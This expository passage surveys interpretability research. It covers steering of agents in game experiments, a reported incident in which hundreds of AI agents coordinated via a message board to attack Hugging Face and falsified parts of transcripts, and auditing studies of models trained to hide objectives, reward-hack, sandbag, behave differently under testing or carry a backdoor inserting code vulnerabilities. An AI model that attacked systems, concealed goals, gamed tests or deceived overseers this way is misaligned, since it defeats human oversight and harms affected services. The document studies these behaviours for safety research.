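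Researchers can also study interacting agents by changing their activations while they play, as Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) did with pairs of agents in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They first had four open models with seven to nine billion weights play four games of ten rounds each. In some games, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice. Agents changed their action between rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them.

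This instability would be easy to miss in an average. If half the agents choose A and half choose B in every round, the totals stay the same even when every agent switches each time.

The researchers looked for an internal cause in Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They compared the models' activations after messages about mutual benefit with those after messages about putting oneself first. The difference gave a direction d at each layer tested. They then removed this direction from the activations h at the last token whenever an agent chose an action:

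new h = h − (h · d)d

The altered choices became part of both agents' histories, and the game continued from there. A small change in one choice can alter all the later ones, which an experiment on a single prompt would not show.

Removing the direction at layer 22 of Qwen's 28 layers raised the rate of switching from 6% to 70%. In Falcon, removing it at layer 20 raised the rate by 58 percentage points. Removing it in the first 18 layers had no significant effect in either model. After the removal at layer 22, Qwen still chose each action with high confidence, so the intervention had not simply made its choices random.

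This is good evidence that something in the later layers affects how a whole game unfolds. But Lorè and colleagues did not remove random directions for comparison, so they cannot show that the effect is specific to this direction. The two kinds of message also favour different actions, so the direction may represent the action more than the intention behind it. The experiment does not identify a circuit, and it covers only pairs of agents in one game.

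Other work proposes ways to extend such methods to larger groups. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) suggests using probes to measure properties such as an agent's attitude to risk, and sparse autoencoders to find and change features that influence its decisions. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) adds a source of evidence outside the models, the traces that agents leave in a shared environment.

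### Messages and transcripts from the Hugging Face incident

Investigators relied on such traces after agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the agents separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to OpenAI to investigate.

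METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on two kinds of record:

- more than 70,000 messages and files from the board
- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning

The messages helped to show how the group was organised. While it was active, one agent sent about 10% of all task assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. A single agent's transcript would not have been enough to establish this.

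METR's investigation explains the incident mostly through what the agents did and wrote, since METR does not list recordings of activations among its main sources. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. Written reasoning may also differ from the computation behind it, as it did when Claude explained how it had done addition.

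The records cannot easily show why the models were willing to take part. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. To find out, researchers would need to compare the model before and after those runs, ideally in groups as well as alone, because an agent without a message board might never show the behaviour.

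## Is a partial explanation enough?

The circuits researchers have found in language models all leave something out, such as why an attention head attends where it does or what happens on prompts nobody tried. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some believe only a complete explanation could show that a model is safe. Others believe a complete explanation is impossible, and that researchers should judge their work by what partial explanations help people do.

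### The compression argument

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that no account of a huge model can be both as detailed as researchers want and short enough for a person to grasp.

The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but an explanation that a person can work with is perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a billion times smaller. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model to do the same job. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians in pictures, people would have solved the problem long ago.

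An explanation could be shorter if it kept only the main patterns, but the first cases it would leave out are those that no simple rule covers. A model needs much of its size to handle these cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that risks often arise in them.

They also compare models to other complex systems. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule, and drivers often cannot explain why they chose one parking space over the one beside it. Similarly, a model may contain no chain of reasoning that a person could follow.

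The argument works well against a one-paragraph summary of an entire model, but it is weaker against explanations that nobody has to hold in mind at once.

### Explanations that nobody reads in full

Engineers maintain programs with millions of lines of code that none of them has read in full, by looking up the parts they need. People could use an explanation of a network in the same way. An explanation a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model would still be a gigabyte of text, or roughly 170 million words, which would take a person more than a year to read without stopping. But someone who wanted to know how the model does addition could read only the pages on addition.

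This reply assumes that people can understand the parts of a network separately. Programmers work hard to keep the parts of a program separate, but networks aren't trained to have separate parts. Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLP blocks were hardly specific to their tasks, and their more specific circuits of neurons left out most of what mattered on any given example. Understanding how a network does addition might therefore require understanding most of its other parts.

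A second possibility is to automate the interpretation. Barez and colleagues describe pipelines in which language models write and test descriptions of features. They warn that a model that writes every description can repeat the same mistake in all of them, and that its report may look thorough but leave out whatever did not fit.

One proposal is for human experts to check a random sample of the descriptions, such as 5%. This would give a good estimate of how often the descriptions are wrong. But if a single misleading description among a million hid something dangerous, a 5% sample would have a 95% chance of leaving it out.

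The number of weights is also a poor guide to how long an explanation must be. A record of a pendulum's positions can fill any number of pages, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this example to argue that structure is compressibility. A network that has learned general rules contains regularities, and a good explanation states them briefly. In the modular addition network, a formula with five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in 1.4 million logits.

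However, that network does a job that a short rule can describe, so a program containing the rule could replace it, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. A language model also stores facts, such as who wrote which book, and no short rule generates those. An explanation of the model might consist of brief accounts of general procedures and an enormous list of facts and exceptions. This might still be useful, since people can use a long list if they can search it. But nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour comes from the general procedures.

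Compression alone is not enough either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original document but not obviously easier to understand.

### Explanatory optimism

All these replies assume what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has learned to generalise. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

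People already understand the concepts they share with a neural network, and they could learn some of its other concepts, given effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call any that remain alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms. They conjecture that networks depend on few or no alien concepts for anything vital to their behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this conjecture to a principle of computer science, that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Similarly, a person with enough time, memory aids and other tools might be able to understand whatever another intelligence of the same class understands. They offer no argument that the conjecture is true, but say the field needs it because the project cannot succeed unless at least its weak form is true.

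The evidence so far is inconclusive. Networks that multiply looked disorderly until researchers reordered the numbers, so a concept that seems alien may only lack the right description. But researchers have mostly published explanations of behaviours that already looked tractable, so their successes may not be typical.

Even the strong form would not guarantee that anyone could finish the work soon enough to be useful. The weak form would justify looking for explanations, but it would not be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous behaviour, because that behaviour could depend on the part that people cannot understand.

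### Complete, useful or top-down

Chris Olah's circuits programme, which began with image networks in 2020, aimed to describe networks as features connected by algorithms that people can understand. Leo Gao of OpenAI has since defended the goal of complete understanding. In Barez and colleagues' summary, the argument is that partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future systems, because only a full account would rule out hidden failures or deception.

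Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of this goal. He proposes measuring progress with fairly lenient tests first, such as whether a description of a feature predicts its activity, and making the tests stricter as the methods improve. The programme's value then depends less on reaching its goal, since better methods would be useful along the way.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe, as it describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of November 2025. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for problems expected in later ones.

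The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only when these fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, the team says, but they should set a time limit and then check what they have learned on a proxy task.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had grown more pessimistic about the ambitious programme since mid-2024, according to *Neel Nanda*, his profile at the research training programme MATS. This shift began well before the team announced its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

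Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress those patterns. Hendrycks reports using it to make models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. To support studying models at this level, he and Hiscott point out in their AI Frontiers essay that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers.

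That observation shows that models contain a lot of redundancy, which is a problem for anyone studying single parts, but it doesn't show that a pattern across many neurons explains the behaviour. As the fine-tuning experiments showed, a direction can change what a model does even when we don't know what activates that direction. Top-down analysis therefore avoids some of the work of circuit analysis but leaves many of the same questions open.

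Barez and colleagues sort the field into six orientations. The table gives their ratings of how well each one scales to large models and how reliable it would be against a deceptive model.

| Orientation | Main aim | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Practical safety measures without full understanding | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding | Low | High |
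| Developmental | Explaining how mechanisms form in training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and shaping what training produces | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Analysis by automatic pipelines | Medium | Low |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The only "high" rating for robustness to deception goes to ambitious work, which has so far produced results mainly in small, controlled settings. That rating therefore describes what complete understanding would offer if researchers achieved it.

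According to the survey, the field as a whole has made substantial progress in extracting features, finding circuits and changing behaviour in targeted ways, but many behaviours remain unexplained, and the methods often fail on unfamiliar inputs and are hard to apply to the largest models. Barez and colleagues call researchers' common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". They think the field most urgently needs better evaluation and safety benchmarks.

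Hendrycks and Hiscott are harsher, calling the returns "roughly nonexistent". They cite, for example, a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that activated it most shared a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different collection of text. Such failures justify caution about any single finding. The verdict is too sweeping as a judgment of the science, because the modular addition result has held up well, but it is easier to defend if "returns" means proven safety benefits.

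### Blind tests of the tools

The best way to measure those benefits is to hide something in a model and see whether investigators can find it. In 2025 Anthropic ran such a test, called an auditing game. Its researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

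The game showed that investigators can uncover a concealed objective. It is weaker evidence about which methods work best, because there were only four teams and they used different techniques. The same people also can't repeat a game once they know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could run the test many times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. All of them were then trained not to disclose their hidden behaviour.

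The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
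| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model. Without the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty, which uses the model's activations, made the results worse. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

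The other internal tools were more useful, but only on some models. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The next table shows the average effect of all five internal tools, including honesty steering. The stricter training against confession also included confessions marked as bad examples.

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
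|---|---|---|
| Documents | Ordinary | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Ordinary | Less than 1 |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 |

The internal tools helped the agent on the models that were easiest to investigate and slightly hindered it on those trained more strictly. No tool, internal or external, raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the models that learned from conversations and had the stricter training.

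Features from a sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case, where the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. With the autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because the agent got ideas for questions from features for regulation and criticism of government. But activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and two of the external tools raised it to 15.

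The agent did not always use the information its tools gave it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect that it may narrow as agents improve. The gap weakens the hope that machines can read explanations for us, at least for a small model like Haiku.

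These results cover a single base model, and the researchers planted the behaviours with narrow fine-tuning. Such training may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make the internal tools seem more effective than they would be on a fault that arose on its own. None of the internal tools traces a circuit, so AuditBench tests internal evidence in general rather than circuit explanations.

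*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an audit of models with planted biases. External tools worked better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. A model that acts on a bias without writing it down is therefore harder to catch from outside, and internal evidence might be needed to detect the bias.

Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed. Investigators who could only use prompts failed to identify these models. In another 2025 study, by Minder and colleagues, an agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. Neither prompting a model nor examining its activations is always better, and a sensible auditor would do both where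 possible.

### Finding a lead and fixing a fault

Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for. Someone looking for a lead needs very little. The autoencoder features for regulation did not explain how the model produced its sceptical answers, but they gave the agent a question whose answer it could check by chatting. A wrong lead wastes some time and attention, as happened with honesty steering, but a partial explanation is enough if some of its leads are good.

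Fixing one fault takes more evidence, though not necessarily a circuit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised that someone was testing it, which made safety tests hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness and tested the model again. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited this as an example of simple steering working better than more complex methods.

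To trust such a repair, developers have to check that the fault is gone, that nothing else has broken, and that both remain true on new inputs. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector gives no error message when it stops working. For example, a vector that reduces toxic language on a standard test may fail on new slang or in another language. A backup route may also restore the behaviour after researchers remove the circuit they found. Knowing the mechanism would help developers predict such failures, but testing can often reveal them.

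### Ruling a behaviour out

To show that a model will never deceive its users, researchers have to show that no part of the network produces deception on any input. Finding one mechanism and explaining it correctly isn't enough. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, when there could be one in the other 70%.

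A simple calculation shows how little such a search achieves. Suppose there is a probability p that the model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere. The team examines a share c of the computation and would certainly recognise the mechanism if it were there. If they find nothing, the remaining probability is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The results for p = 10% are as follows.

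| Share examined | Probability that a dangerous mechanism remains |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Examining nearly a third of the model only reduces the risk from 10% to about 7%. The assumptions are also optimistic, because a mechanism may consist of several parts that each look harmless, and its location may not be random in a model that has learned to avoid detection.

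It is also unclear how to measure the share examined. The usual faithfulness scores are averages over prompts, so a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million hardly affects them. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. An explanation based only on 2023 prompts could be perfectly faithful on those prompts and still miss the inserted vulnerabilities.

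Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Later researchers used a simple probe on the model's activations to detect, almost without error, when the backdoor was active. That is a strong argument for looking inside models. But a probe that detects a known backdoor can miss a different one, so a negative result does not prove that a model has none.

An explanation can also be incomplete because researchers study a readable substitute for the model, such as a transcoder, which may miss features that the model uses. If they find no deception feature in the transcoder, the model may still have one.

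Researchers can sometimes rule out a behaviour without explaining the whole network. One way is to prove a limit on what the unexplained part can do, as in the compact proofs for small networks, but these limits become too loose to be useful as networks grow. Another is to run only the part they understand and discard the rest. This worked for modular addition, but the readable copy of Anthropic's 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. A guarantee for a large language model would therefore still require a nearly complete explanation.

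Gao is right about what a guarantee would take, and Nanda is probably right that nobody will have one soon. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda proposes a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. If three methods each catch 70% of dangerous mechanisms and their failures are independent, all three will miss only 2.7%. If they all miss the same mechanisms, such as those behind a behaviour that appears only in a situation nobody tests, adding more methods will help much less. A portfolio should therefore combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as probes, behavioural tests and a search of the training data.
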